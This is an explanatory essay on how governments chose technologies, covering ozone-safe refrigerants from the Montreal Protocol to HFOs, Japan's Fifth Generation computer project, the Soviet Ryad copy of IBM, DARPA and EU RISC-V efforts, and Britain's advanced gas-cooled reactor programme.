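The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally required only a halving of CFC consumption by the end of the century, but governments soon tightened it. Its current text froze industrial countries' consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it to a quarter of that level in 1994 and ended it in 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential. Producers could continue to supply developing countries until 2010. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by importing CFCs instead of making them.

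Governments can speed up the cuts for any chemical already in the Protocol by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrial countries. The result binds every party. Adding a new group of chemicals is much harder, because governments have to amend the treaty and each then decides whether to ratify the amendment.

The treaty left the choice of substitutes to firms, which decide what to make, and national regulators, which decide what to allow. Expert panels advise on what is feasible. Industrial countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' extra costs. The treaty's main guidance on substitutes concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone than CFCs. From 1996 governments had to "endeavour to ensure" that people used HCFCs only where nothing better for the environment was available, a requirement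 that is hard to enforce.

### The rival refrigerants

HCFCs contain hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. The other candidates were ammonia, carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons such as isobutane, all simple substances that engineers had known for generations.

| Refrigerant | Harm to ozone (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming over 100 years (CO₂ = 1) | Flammability | Toxicity | Cost |
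|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,890 | None | Low | Cheap |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | None | Low | Cheap, already in mass production |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | None | Low | Dearer gas, and compressors need a different oil |
| Isobutane | 0 | 8 | High | Low | Cheap gas, but factories need fire protection |
| Ammonia | 0 | 0 | Mild | High | Cheap gas, but it corrodes copper pipes |
| Carbon dioxide | 0 | 1 | None | Low, but can suffocate | Cheap gas, but high pressure needs stronger equipment |

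Most of the warming figures come from the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2011). They are per kilogram of gas and leave out the electricity an appliance uses, which usually warms the climate more than its refrigerant does. If a refrigerator holds 100 grams of HFC-134a and all of it eventually escapes, it warms the climate as much as 143 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If the refrigerator uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year for 15 years, and each kilowatt-hour causes half a kilogram of emissions, its electricity adds 3,000 kilograms. An isobutane model that used 5 per cent more electricity would lose its whole advantage. But the treaty's expert panel reported in 2010 that hydrocarbons and HFC-134a performed equally well in most cases.

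### How the fluorinated gases got ahead

HCFCs started with a large advantage because chemical companies already made HCFC-22 for air conditioners. In 1992 governments brought HCFCs under the treaty, allowing them temporarily but setting an end date. From 1996 an industrial country could consume as much HCFC as it had in 1989, plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. This allowance was larger than it looks because the treaty weights each chemical by its harm to ozone, and HCFC-22 does only 5.5 per cent as much harm as CFC-12. For every 100 tonnes of CFC-12 it had used in 1989, a country could add about 51 tonnes of HCFC-22. The limit fell in steps to zero in 2020, with a small allowance until 2030, mainly for servicing old equipment.

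HFCs had no limit, because they did not damage ozone. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid re-equipping twice therefore had good reason to go straight to HFC-134a.

The chemical companies also stood to profit more from some substitutes than from others. The Open University's *Working with our environment* notes that suppliers who argued for transitional compounds owned some of the patents on HCFCs and HFCs. From the late 1980s the big CFC producers jointly paid for toxicity tests on these gases. Nobody stood to earn much by testing propane, which anyone could sell. Dr Preisendanz, one of the scientists behind the hydrocarbon refrigerator, complained in 1996 that the industry had looked only for "substances they could patent" (quoted in NBC New York's *Climate-Friendly Greenfreezers Come to the United States*). He was promoting his own design, but the patents did give suppliers the incentive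 he described.

Safety codes were another obstacle to flammable refrigerants. After decades in which nearly every household refrigerator used a nonflammable gas, a manufacturer that wanted to use a flammable one had to show that it was safe, usually under codes that other manufacturers had helped write. This caution was reasonable, since a leak of flammable gas in a kitchen can kill someone, but it meant that fire risk counted heavily against a refrigerant at a time when its contribution to global warming received little attention.

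The Multilateral Fund's early projects converted some refrigerator factories to HFC-134a and others to hydrocarbons. Owners who had just re-equipped their factories for HFC-134a were unlikely to want to convert them again soon.

### Greenfreeze

DKK Scharfenstein, a refrigerator maker in Saxony later renamed Foron, broke the pattern when it was close to collapse. It had belonged to the East German state, and after reunification it passed to the Treuhand, the agency that sold or closed such firms.

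In February 1992, Greenpeace met the scientists working on hydrocarbon cooling and brought them together with the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Company Puts Faith in Freon-Free Fridge* (1995) reports that in July Greenpeace paid for ten prototypes under a $17,000 contract. A week later the Treuhand announced plans to liquidate the firm. The Treuhand's liquidation director tried to stop the press conference where the company planned to show the refrigerator. The chief executive, Eberhard Günther, threatened to unveil it anyway and resign in front of the cameras.

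The prototypes used propane and isobutane as the refrigerant and polystyrene as insulation. West German makers considered polystyrene obsolete. The historian Sylvia Wölfel explains that East Germany had kept using it largely because of shortages, and that it happened to need no CFCs. Production models used insulating foam made with another hydrocarbon, cyclopentane.

Rival manufacturers warned about fire and energy use. Greenpeace recalls that chemical companies also claimed its campaign would "interrupt the cold-chain" that keeps food fresh. Down To Earth's *Freezing the green fridge* cites a consultant who said buyers cared too little about environmental performance for manufacturers to risk launching a new and probably more expensive product. At the time, only one household model on sale in Britain, a Danish chest freezer, used the fluorinated rival, HFC-134a. HFC-134a was ahead in investment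 and official favour but had hardly any installed base.

Greenpeace showed there was demand by advertising for orders. ACR Latinoamérica's *Pioneer of hydrocarbon refrigeration dies* reports 70,000 orders in three weeks, while Down To Earth's *The Greenfreeze revolution* (1993) gives 65,000. The first refrigerators left the factory on 15 March 1993, and Foron had sold 100,000 by September. Bosch, Siemens, Liebherr and Miele stopped resisting and brought out their own hydrocarbon models, according to *25 Years Greenfreeze*, a history by the German development agency GIZ. Foron went bankrupt in 1996, since anyone could copy the design and Foron had no lasting protection from larger firms.

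By 2010 about a third of the 100 million household refrigerators and freezers made worldwide each year used isobutane or a blend containing it. The German government did little to bring this about, and the Treuhand nearly closed the factory. But no German rule kept hydrocarbon refrigerators off the market, so a campaign group and a desperate manufacturer could test a variant that the industry had dismissed.

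### The late American approval

They could not have sold it so easily in the United States. Since 1994 the EPA has kept a list of approved substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals under its Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP). The underlying law prohibits using a substitute that may harm health or the environment if the EPA has identified an available alternative with a lower overall risk. Anyone introducing a new substitute must notify the agency at least 90 days ahead and supply health and safety data.

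This test was broad enough to cover global warming. But the agency could approve a gas without restrictions by publishing a notice, while a gas that needed safety conditions had to go through a full rulemaking, with a proposal and public comments. A flammable refrigerant would nearly always need conditions.

The EPA approved HFC-134a for household refrigerators in its first lists. It approved isobutane only in December 2011, when manufacturers had been using hydrocarbons in Germany, Britain, Australia and Japan for more than 15 years. The applications from General Electric, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and others date from 2007 to 2009, so the agency's review explains only the last few years of the delay. Contracting Business' *EPA Allows Hydrocarbons in U.S* (2011) mentions several years of effort by users such as Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's. American refrigerator makers had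 already converted to HFC-134a, and they made larger models, often with electric defrosting heaters that could ignite a leak.

The EPA concluded that hydrocarbons would carry a higher fire risk than other refrigerants unless it set conditions on their use. It limited each household cooling circuit to 57 grams of refrigerant, required warning labels and red marks on the pipes, and banned hydrocarbons from older equipment. EPA (2018) revised the conditions to match an updated industry safety standard, raising the limit to 150 grams.

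Removing an approved gas proved harder than adding one. In 2015 the EPA tried to take HFC-134a off its list of approved substitutes for several uses. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the agency could bar firms from replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs, but could not use this law to make firms that had already switched give up HFCs. In 2020 Congress passed a separate law to reduce HFCs.

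### The second phase-down

The Montreal Protocol was leading manufacturers to replace CFCs, often with HFCs, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 counted HFCs among the greenhouse gases that industrial countries promised to cut. In 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and because the world was buying more cooling equipment.

That October, after seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs into the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries must cut consumption by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 per cent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to cut by 85 per cent. The limits are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a firm can sell more of a gas that causes less warming. Governments again avoided naming a replacement.

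The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. It estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The secretariat has an interest in a good result, and the warming estimates depend on how much HFC people would have used without the amendment. The peak is firmer evidence, though it is based on only one year of decline.

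Developing countries now have to finish phasing out HCFCs while they start phasing down HFCs. The treaty's expert panel estimated that this would require $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund between 2027 and 2029, as allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, including $335 million the Fund had not yet spent.

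### HFOs and forever chemicals

Chemical companies responded to the limits on HFCs with another family of fluorinated gases, hydrofluoroolefins, or HFOs. These contain a double bond that makes them break down within days or weeks, so they cause very little direct warming. A 2006 European directive barred new cars, in stages ending in 2017, from using air-conditioning gases with more than 150 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Both HFO-1234yf and carbon dioxide met the limit. Daimler preferred carbon dioxide for a time after HFO-1234yf caught fire in its tests, but nearly every carmaker chose the HFO, which required fewer changes to existing equipment.

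HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), one of the very persistent fluorinated substances called PFAS, or forever chemicals. HFC-134a also forms TFA, but in smaller and less certain amounts. A modelling study led by the University of Bristol found that HFO-1234yf may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA worldwide as HFC-134a, although emissions of HFC-134a are about 22 times higher. Technology Networks' *"Climate-Friendly" Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe* (2026) reports that over parts of Europe, TFA deposition from HFO-1234yf may be up to 3.6 times that from HFC-134a. The three-quarters figure assumes that HFC-134a yields little TFA, and would be lower if the yield were higher.

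In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction. The classification would be based on the harm TFA can do at some dose, not on whether people now take in enough to be harmed. The European Commission has not yet decided on it.

It must also decide what to do about PFAS as a group. On 19 November 2026 the agency's economic committee backed a general ban with exemptions for particular uses and staggered transition periods, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026). The list of exemptions is unfinished, and member states have yet to vote. Chemours, which makes HFOs, has supported a car industry request to extend the transition for fluorinated refrigerants beyond 2040, according to a company statement in Europa Press' *Chemours respalda ampliar el plazo de transición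 de los refrigerantes fluorados* (2026). The chemical industry also argues that a PFAS ban would regulate these gases twice. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe replies in *DUH entlarvt Falschaussagen der Chemieindustrie zur Beschränkung von PFAS* that 40,000 tonnes of refrigerants a year escape existing rules.

### Was the bridge worth building?

Ending CFCs brought very large benefits for the climate and the ozone layer. Velders, Andersen and colleagues found in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (2007) that the treaty had already done far more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol's first targets would. Environmental Protection's *NOAA Report Finds Efforts to Protect Earth's Ozone Layer Also Helped Slow* (2007) equates the avoided warming with 7 to 12 years of rising carbon dioxide concentrations. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone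 would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The 2007 paper's co-authors included an employee of the EPA and one of DuPont, which had made CFCs and then their fluorinated substitutes. That is a reason for care, but the bigger difficulty is that the paper compares the real world with one in which ozone-depleting chemicals kept building up. This shows the value of giving up CFCs, but not whether HCFCs and HFCs were the best way to do it.

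Their defenders can fairly argue that replacing CFCs quickly mattered. Suppose a country can replace CFC-12 with HFC-134a today or with isobutane in a year. By the figures in the table, and assuming equal leaks by weight, waiting adds 9,460 units of warming for each kilogram that leaks in a year. Isobutane then saves 1,422 units a year, so it takes almost seven years to make up for the delay, even before counting the damage to ozone.

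European refrigerator makers did not face that trade-off, because Greenfreeze went on sale almost three years before the CFC deadline of 1996. Most makers of spray cans and many electronics firms also managed without fluorinated substitutes. The case for using these substitutes as a bridge is strongest for air conditioners, which hold much more refrigerant than a refrigerator, and for cars, whose refrigerant pipes leak and can break in a collision.

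A test in 1990 that covered warming as well as ozone depletion would probably have led to a different choice for each use. Ammonia was already standard in large cold stores. Isobutane would have looked best for household refrigerators, but nobody had yet done the necessary safety trials on a modern model. HFC-134a might still have been chosen for cars, because carbon dioxide systems were years from production.

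Such a test was possible at the time. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, published in 1990, put the warming effect of HFC-134a at 1,200 times that of carbon dioxide. Governments could have allowed HFCs where no alternative was ready and set a date for phasing them out, as they did with HCFCs two years later. They could also have paid for the missing hydrocarbon trials, and Greenpeace's ten prototypes suggest a first attempt would have been cheap.

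Even that test might eventually have led to HFOs, since they meet both the ozone and warming criteria. Scientists were studying TFA from HFC-134a in the 1990s but generally thought the amounts were too small to matter. Because regulators cannot test for every harm in advance, they can give some preference to substances that people have used for a century, such as ammonia and isobutane, whose main dangers are well known and occur near the equipment.

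## State-backed computer architectures

Computers improved so quickly in the late twentieth century that a government could back a promising design and see ordinary machines overtake it within a few years. A careful comparison of refrigerants, by contrast, can stay useful for decades because the cooling properties of a chemical such as isobutane don't change.

A computer's architecture is its design as a programmer sees it. The most important part is the instruction set, the list of basic operations the processor can carry out. A program built for one instruction set will not run directly on another, so network effects favour whichever architecture is already popular. The Soviet Union copied the world's most popular architecture, and then in the 1980s Japan tried to create a new one.

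### Japan's Fifth Generation project

By the end of the 1970s Japanese computer makers had roughly caught up with their foreign rivals, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to try something more original. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reports an account by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the Fifth Generation project. From 1979 to 1981 a committee held more than a hundred meetings and discussed five kinds of technology, including supercomputers for scientific calculation and fast workstations. It chose machines that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. MITI accepted the risk because it wanted Japan to contribute to world science rather than keep catching up.

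In 1982 MITI and the manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. The companies lent ICOT most of its researchers for three-year terms. MITI spent about 54 billion yen over 11 years, or $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

ICOT based all its work on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer supplies facts and rules rather than step-by-step instructions, and the computer uses them to answer questions. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Yumi's grandparent, the computer looks for Yumi's parent, finds Ken, then looks for Ken's parent and finds Aiko. Each such step is a logical inference, and engineers rated the machines in logical inferences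 per second, or LIPS.

Conventional computers carried out one instruction at a time. ICOT wanted a parallel inference machine, in which many processors would work on the same problem. Logic programs seemed to suit such a machine. If the facts also include the name of Yumi's mother, one processor can look for Ken's parents while another looks for her mother's parents.

The project began with Prolog, the best-known logic language. Prolog tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails, which makes the work hard to divide among processors. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a language in which the program commits to one rule and never goes back, and ICOT based its main language, KL1, on this idea. The processors no longer had to keep track of alternatives, but KL1 lost Prolog's automatic search. A program that commits to Yumi's mother, whose parents nobody recorded, will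 never find Aiko unless the programmer has written the search by hand. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, admired much of the work but thought KL1 unsuitable for most users. He also regretted that programmers had to specify which parts should run in parallel.

ICOT's first machines were workstations called PSI, and its last were the parallel inference machines, or PIMs. The processor of the first PSI took up more than ten circuit boards, while a PIM processor fitted on one. Against the plan of 1981, the project did as follows:

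| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 100 to 150 million LIPS |
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | About 1,000 processors in total, apparently spread over several machines |
| Ten years | Eleven years, then two more to spread the results |
| Computers that process knowledge | Demonstration programs in law, genetics, chip design and other fields |

The lower speed is from Warren and the higher one is from Feigenbaum and Shrobe's *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). Prolog systems reached at most 40,000 LIPS when MITI announced the project, so even the lower speed is a 2,500-fold increase. This slightly overstates the improvement, because an inference in KL1 does somewhat less work than one in Prolog. The count of processors is from ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, which also reports that parallel programs ran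 dozens or hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. Warren replied that ICOT still had to show that its programs beat other methods that took a similar effort.

### Overtaken by ordinary processors

ICOT designed its own processors to run logic programs. Warren wrote that by 1992 the best commercial processors ran these programs at least as fast as ICOT's PSI workstations. Those commercial processors were RISC chips, which use a small set of simple instructions. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to ICOT's parallel machines, the PIMs, if somebody moved ICOT's software to them.

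Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, explained this by the size of the market. Suppose a processor costs $50 million to develop. That comes to $100,000 per processor if the maker sells 500, but only $50 if it sells a million. The mass-market firm can also spend its revenue on improving later models, until they compete with specialised processors at the tasks those were designed for.

Timing also matters. If engineers design a specialised processor five times as fast as today's ordinary ones, and ordinary ones double in speed every 18 months, the ordinary ones will catch up in about three and a half years. Furukawa reported that the number of circuits on a chip was doubling every 18 months.

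| Time taken to build the specialised processor | Its speed on completion (ordinary processor = 1) | Time before ordinary processors catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 | 2 years 6 months |
| 3 years | 1.25 | 6 months |
| 5 years | 0.5 | None, as they are already ahead |

If ordinary processors doubled in speed only every five years, the machine from the three-year project would be 3.3 times as fast as they were when it was finished, and would stay ahead for more than eight years. So a government that backs a special design also needs a good forecast of how fast ordinary processors will improve. The designers can bring out new versions, as ICOT did, but sales in a small market cannot pay for many of them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, still believed that hardware made for logic would have an advantage, though he accepted that ordinary machines might catch up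 before the special one was ready.

Few customers wanted to run logic programs, so faster hardware would not have been enough. The most promising commercial use of AI in the early 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Somebody had to write and update the rules, and the programs worked poorly on cases the rules did not cover. Companies tried expert systems but had no established methods for developing them. Researchers later turned mostly to programs that learn from data, which need fast arithmetic more than logical inference. Feigenbaum and Shrobe conclude that the manufacturers lost enthusiasm because ICOT had no stream of useful applications and used only a non-mainstream language.

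### Was it meant to produce a computer?

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that industrial competitiveness was never the project's goal, and that it succeeded as basic research for the benefit of the international community. Furukawa's account of the planning supports them on the goal. But the plan also set a target speed for a prototype ten years ahead, which is unusual in basic research. Stevens, in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, noticed confusion about whether the project was basic research or advanced development. Warren thought that ICOT was trying to do research within a framework designed for industrial development, whose milestones and promised hardware made it hard to change direction. ICOT said it planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, but this planning never led it to drop the specialised processors.

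The claim that the project trained people is easier to support. Bibel put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but also credited it with teaching hundreds of young Japanese researchers the state of the art. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) found that it had produced unusually many PhDs and several professors, though he wondered whether a national project was needed to do that. Odagiri and colleagues, in *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research* (1997), thought borrowing staff was a good way to work around a Japanese labour market in which researchers seldom changed employers. They considered the spread of knowledge the main benefit, but doubted that the project was a model for others.

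Several of these judgements come from a 1992 workshop to which ICOT invited foreign scientists who had cooperated with it. Many of them worked on logic programming, and Warren hoped for a joint project. These interests make their praise somewhat less credible and their criticism of the hardware more credible.

In 1982 ICOT had a reasonable case for building its own machines, because hardly any large parallel computers existed. Tarnlund adds in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that Japan was strong in hardware. The case weakened every year as commercial processors improved. Training researchers does not justify the machines either, since the researchers could have learned as much by writing software for standard ones. After the project ended, ICOT began moving KL1 to ordinary Unix computers so that other people could use it.

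### The Soviet copy of System/360

In the 1960s, Soviet factories made several incompatible families of computers. The most advanced was the BESM-6, designed at Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) describes it as close to the Western state of the art. Factories built only about 350 of them in two decades.

In the mid-1960s officials decided to replace this variety with a single compatible family, Ryad ("row"), also called the Unified System. IBM had announced such a family, System/360, in 1964. Its small and large models ran the same programs, and it soon dominated the Western market. Lebedev's institute led the Soviet project at first. A participant recalls, in an essay published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, that the institute found good points in IBM's series in a 1966 report.

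One argument for following IBM was that it would make it easier to exchange data with the rest of the world. System/360 handled data in units of eight bits, while the BESM-6 used six and the Minsk-32, another Soviet model, used seven. The bigger argument was that a country whose machines ran the same instructions as IBM's could use IBM's main operating system and a large stock of Western application programs. Fred Brooks, who managed that operating system, later estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years of work. Soviet engineers would copy the instruction set but design the circuits themselves, using their own components. They still had to adapt the software, and the Russian Virtual Computer Museum credits much of that work to a large intake of new graduates.

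The main alternative to copying IBM was to work with the British manufacturer ICL. Its System 4 could run many System/360 application programs, though not IBM's operating systems. ICL was willing to cooperate openly, so Soviet engineers would have had documents and advice instead of working out IBM's design alone. By most accounts Lebedev preferred this option. But East German engineers were already copying IBM, and far more software existed for IBM's machines than for ICL's. According to the CIA, the final decision to follow IBM apparently came in 1969, when five allied countries joined the project, though work on some models must have started earlier. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) also places the change of policy in the second half of the 1960s.

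The planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running by 1980. *RYAD*, an internet forum post and so a weak source, puts the total ever installed at more than 15,000. It also reports that few were fully compatible with IBM's computers, that they had a reputation for breaking down, and that they got features such as virtual memory years late. Even so, the countries involved built about forty times as many Ryads as BESM-6s. They got a common family of computers and a great deal of ready-made software, but the machines were fewer and of lower quality than planned.

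Critics and defenders of the Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers disagree about whether it caused the Soviet lag in computing. Critics point out that copying cannot begin until the original is on sale. The first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling System/370, the successor to the line they copied. Copying also gave Soviet designers fewer chances to build machines based on their own ideas. Defenders reply that the lag already existed and came from poor components, which would have held back any design.

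Two comparisons support the defenders of copying. Lebedev's institute went on designing original computers for the military, the Elbrus series, which also trailed the best American machines despite their high priority. In Japan, Fujitsu and Hitachi built large computers that ran IBM's software, with MITI's encouragement, and by the 1980s their fastest models rivalled IBM's. Both companies had good chips and had to compete for customers. Copying probably guaranteed that Ryad would always be a few years behind IBM, but it does not explain why the gap was so wide.

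### Strategic Computing

The United States responded to Japan's project with a larger and more varied one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. The money went to parallel computers, chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, an electronic assistant for pilots, battle management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army. This list comes from *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of the programme's main history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

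DARPA backed several parallel architectures. Thinking Machines' Connection Machine had up to 65,536 very simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. Tarnlund thought this made it more specialised than ICOT's computer. BBN's Butterfly linked ordinary Motorola processors that could each carry out different instructions. Carnegie Mellon University's Warp passed data along a row of processors, each of which did part of the calculation.

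None of these machines lasted long as a product. Thinking Machines released a model built from standard processors in 1991 and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the programme's results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. The general approach behind the Butterfly, connecting large numbers of mass-produced processors, became the usual way to build a supercomputer. Carnegie Mellon also continued its work on self-driving vehicles.

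DARPA funded several rivals, as David's advice on standards would suggest. This did not protect its special designs from the improvement of ordinary chips, but it meant that some of the engineers DARPA paid were already building with those chips. Japan could have done the same within its budget by giving part of ICOT's hardware money to a group using commercial processors.

### State support for RISC-V

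Governments that want an architecture of their own can now use RISC-V instead of inventing one or copying one without permission. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use without buying a licence, unlike those of Intel and the British firm Arm. Designers can build different processors for it that share much of the same software.

The European Union's supercomputing body is paying for RISC-V processors through a project called DARE. EuroHPC JU (2025) gives European autonomy as the main reason for choosing RISC-V. heise online's *RISC-V chips for a digitally autonomous EU* puts the funding at €240 million, shared among 38 partners. The partners plan a general-purpose processor led by the Czech firm Codasip, an AI processor led by Axelera AI in the Netherlands, and a chip for high-precision scientific work led by Openchip in Catalonia. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates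 the project, although it had been one of the main supporters of Arm processors for supercomputers, according to The Next Platform. The wider agreement runs until 2030. The first phase began in March 2025 and is due to last three years, so in 2026 the partners are still developing the chips.

China has a similar motive, because American export rules restrict the advanced chips it can buy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, has developed an open RISC-V processor called XiangShan.

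EuroHPC also describes RISC-V as energy-efficient, but a processor's energy use depends much more on its detailed design and the factory that makes it than on its instruction set. Manufacturing also limits Europe's autonomy, since most of the world's advanced chip plants are in Asia. Europe has at least not committed to a single architecture, because EuroHPC has also funded Rhea1, a processor that uses Arm's instruction set.

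DARE has better software prospects than ICOT had, because RISC-V already runs Linux and the common programming languages. Its chips will still have to compete with those of much larger firms that release new models every year or two. EuroHPC buys supercomputers itself, so it can give DARE's chips a large first order, which the PIMs never had. If the chips are slower than their rivals, European scientists will wait longer for their results in exchange for the autonomy.

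## Nuclear reactor types in Britain and France

A government that orders several nuclear power stations of a poor type is stuck with them for much longer than it would be with a slow computer, which it can replace within a few years. Each station takes most of a decade to build and may run for forty years. Britain and France both started with gas-cooled reactors of their own design. France switched to an American type in 1969, while Britain was still ordering its own in the late 1970s.

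Most reactors need a fuel, a moderator and a coolant. The fuel is uranium, whose atoms release heat and fast neutrons when they split. The moderator slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and the coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The first British and French power reactors used natural uranium, graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide gas as the coolant. Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Water absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a few per cent of the easily split uranium-235 instead of the natural 0.7 per cent. The most common kind, the pressurised water reactor (PWR), keeps the water under enough pressure to stay liquid. In a boiling water reactor, the water turns to steam in the core.

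Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a series of blog posts, traces the British preference for gas-cooled reactors to nuclear weapons. Britain wanted plutonium for bombs before it had a plant to enrich uranium, and a graphite reactor could make plutonium from natural uranium. Engineers then adapted this design to generate electricity. By the 1960s they had developed it into the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which used slightly enriched fuel and ran hotter, so it turned more of its heat into electricity.

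### The bids for Dungeness B

In April 1964 the British government announced a second series of nuclear stations, starting with Dungeness B on the Kent coast. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that would own the station, pressed for American technology, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*. The state-run Atomic Energy Authority favoured the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which it had designed. The Board agreed to consider both, but Hansard (1964) records a minister admitting that the Board had issued a specification only for the AGR.

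The Board received the bids in February 1965. In May the Minister of Power, Fred Lee, announced that an AGR had won, and called it "the greatest breakthrough of all time". The Board did not publish its comparison of the bids until the end of July (Hansard, 1965).

The winning bid was based on little experience. The Authority's prototype produced 30 megawatts, and each of the two reactors at Dungeness B was meant to produce about 600. The Authority also helped the Board assess the bids, so it was judging its own design.

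Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, uses government archives to show how little of this anyone checked. The Board refused to give the Ministry of Power's scientific advisers the figures they needed to compare British and American reactors. Officials in the ministry's electricity division feared that the pressure vessel's design was essentially unfinished and that changes could be very expensive. At the Treasury, the economist Alec Cairncross suspected that the assessment was biased, but his colleagues felt they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge it. Kelsey thinks the Treasury would have objected more strongly if it had known about the ministry's worries. In 1966 the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told his officials that disrupting the programme would be unwise because it might harm exports, but no foreign country ever bought an AGR.

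The price looked attractive partly because of assumptions about the station's performance. NZPA's *Atom Power Wins Against Coal*, a press report from August 1965, put the cost of electricity from a new coal station at about 0.54 old pence per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear electricity could cost 0.41 pence, but only if the station lasted 30 years and produced 75 per cent of its maximum output.

Dungeness B was supposed to open in 1970. According to Kay's *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (2002), the winning consortium ran into technical problems and fell apart in 1969, and the Board had to take over the project. Kelsey says the station was completed in 1983, and Kay says it entered service in 1987. It then took several more years to reach its rated output. The building cost had more than doubled, even after allowing for inflation. According to EDF's *Dungeness B power station*, the owner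 began the final removal of fuel in June 2021.

Between 1967 and 1969 Britain ordered four more AGR stations, using two modified designs. It had now committed to five stations and three designs before any had produced electricity. The later stations also ran far behind schedule and cost several times their budgets.

### What the mistake cost

In *Two British Errors* (1977), the economist David Henderson estimated that the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde had together lost Britain £4.4 billion at 1975 prices, of which the AGR accounted for up to £2.1 billion. Henderson, who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, reached the AGR figure by comparing the programme with a hypothetical one in which Britain built light-water reactors with American technology for £132 per kilowatt at 1973 prices.

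Soft Machines questions that assumption. Britain eventually built one PWR, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995 and cost £2 billion at 1987 prices. Henderson's figure implies a cost of about £800 million. The first five AGR stations had a planned capacity of about 6.2 million kilowatts. Light-water reactors of the same capacity would have cost £820 million at £132 per kilowatt. If they had overrun as badly as Sizewell B, the extra cost would have been about £1.2 billion, or roughly £1.75 billion at 1975 prices. That would cancel most of Henderson's upper estimate.

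But Sizewell B is a harsh test because it was the only one of its kind in Britain, and its designers had to meet stricter safety requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Several PWRs ordered together in the 1960s would probably have cost less each. French experience, described below, suggests that Henderson's price was realistic for a country that built them well.

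Henderson also thought the mistake had gone uncorrected for so long because state engineers who favoured the project had too much control over the advice ministers received. British administrative habits made this worse, because each department presented a single view to the Cabinet and officials gave their advice anonymously. Doubters in one department could not easily find allies in another, and nobody was personally responsible for advice that turned out badly.

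Kelsey's archival evidence largely supports this account of the 1960s, but he disagrees with Henderson's further claim that the government had learned nothing by the late 1970s. In 1977 the Cabinet's own policy staff recommended building two last AGR stations, to preserve the construction industry, and then moving to the American PWR. They estimated that this would save Britain £15 billion to £20 billion over twenty years. Ministers ordered the two AGRs but would not commit to the PWR.

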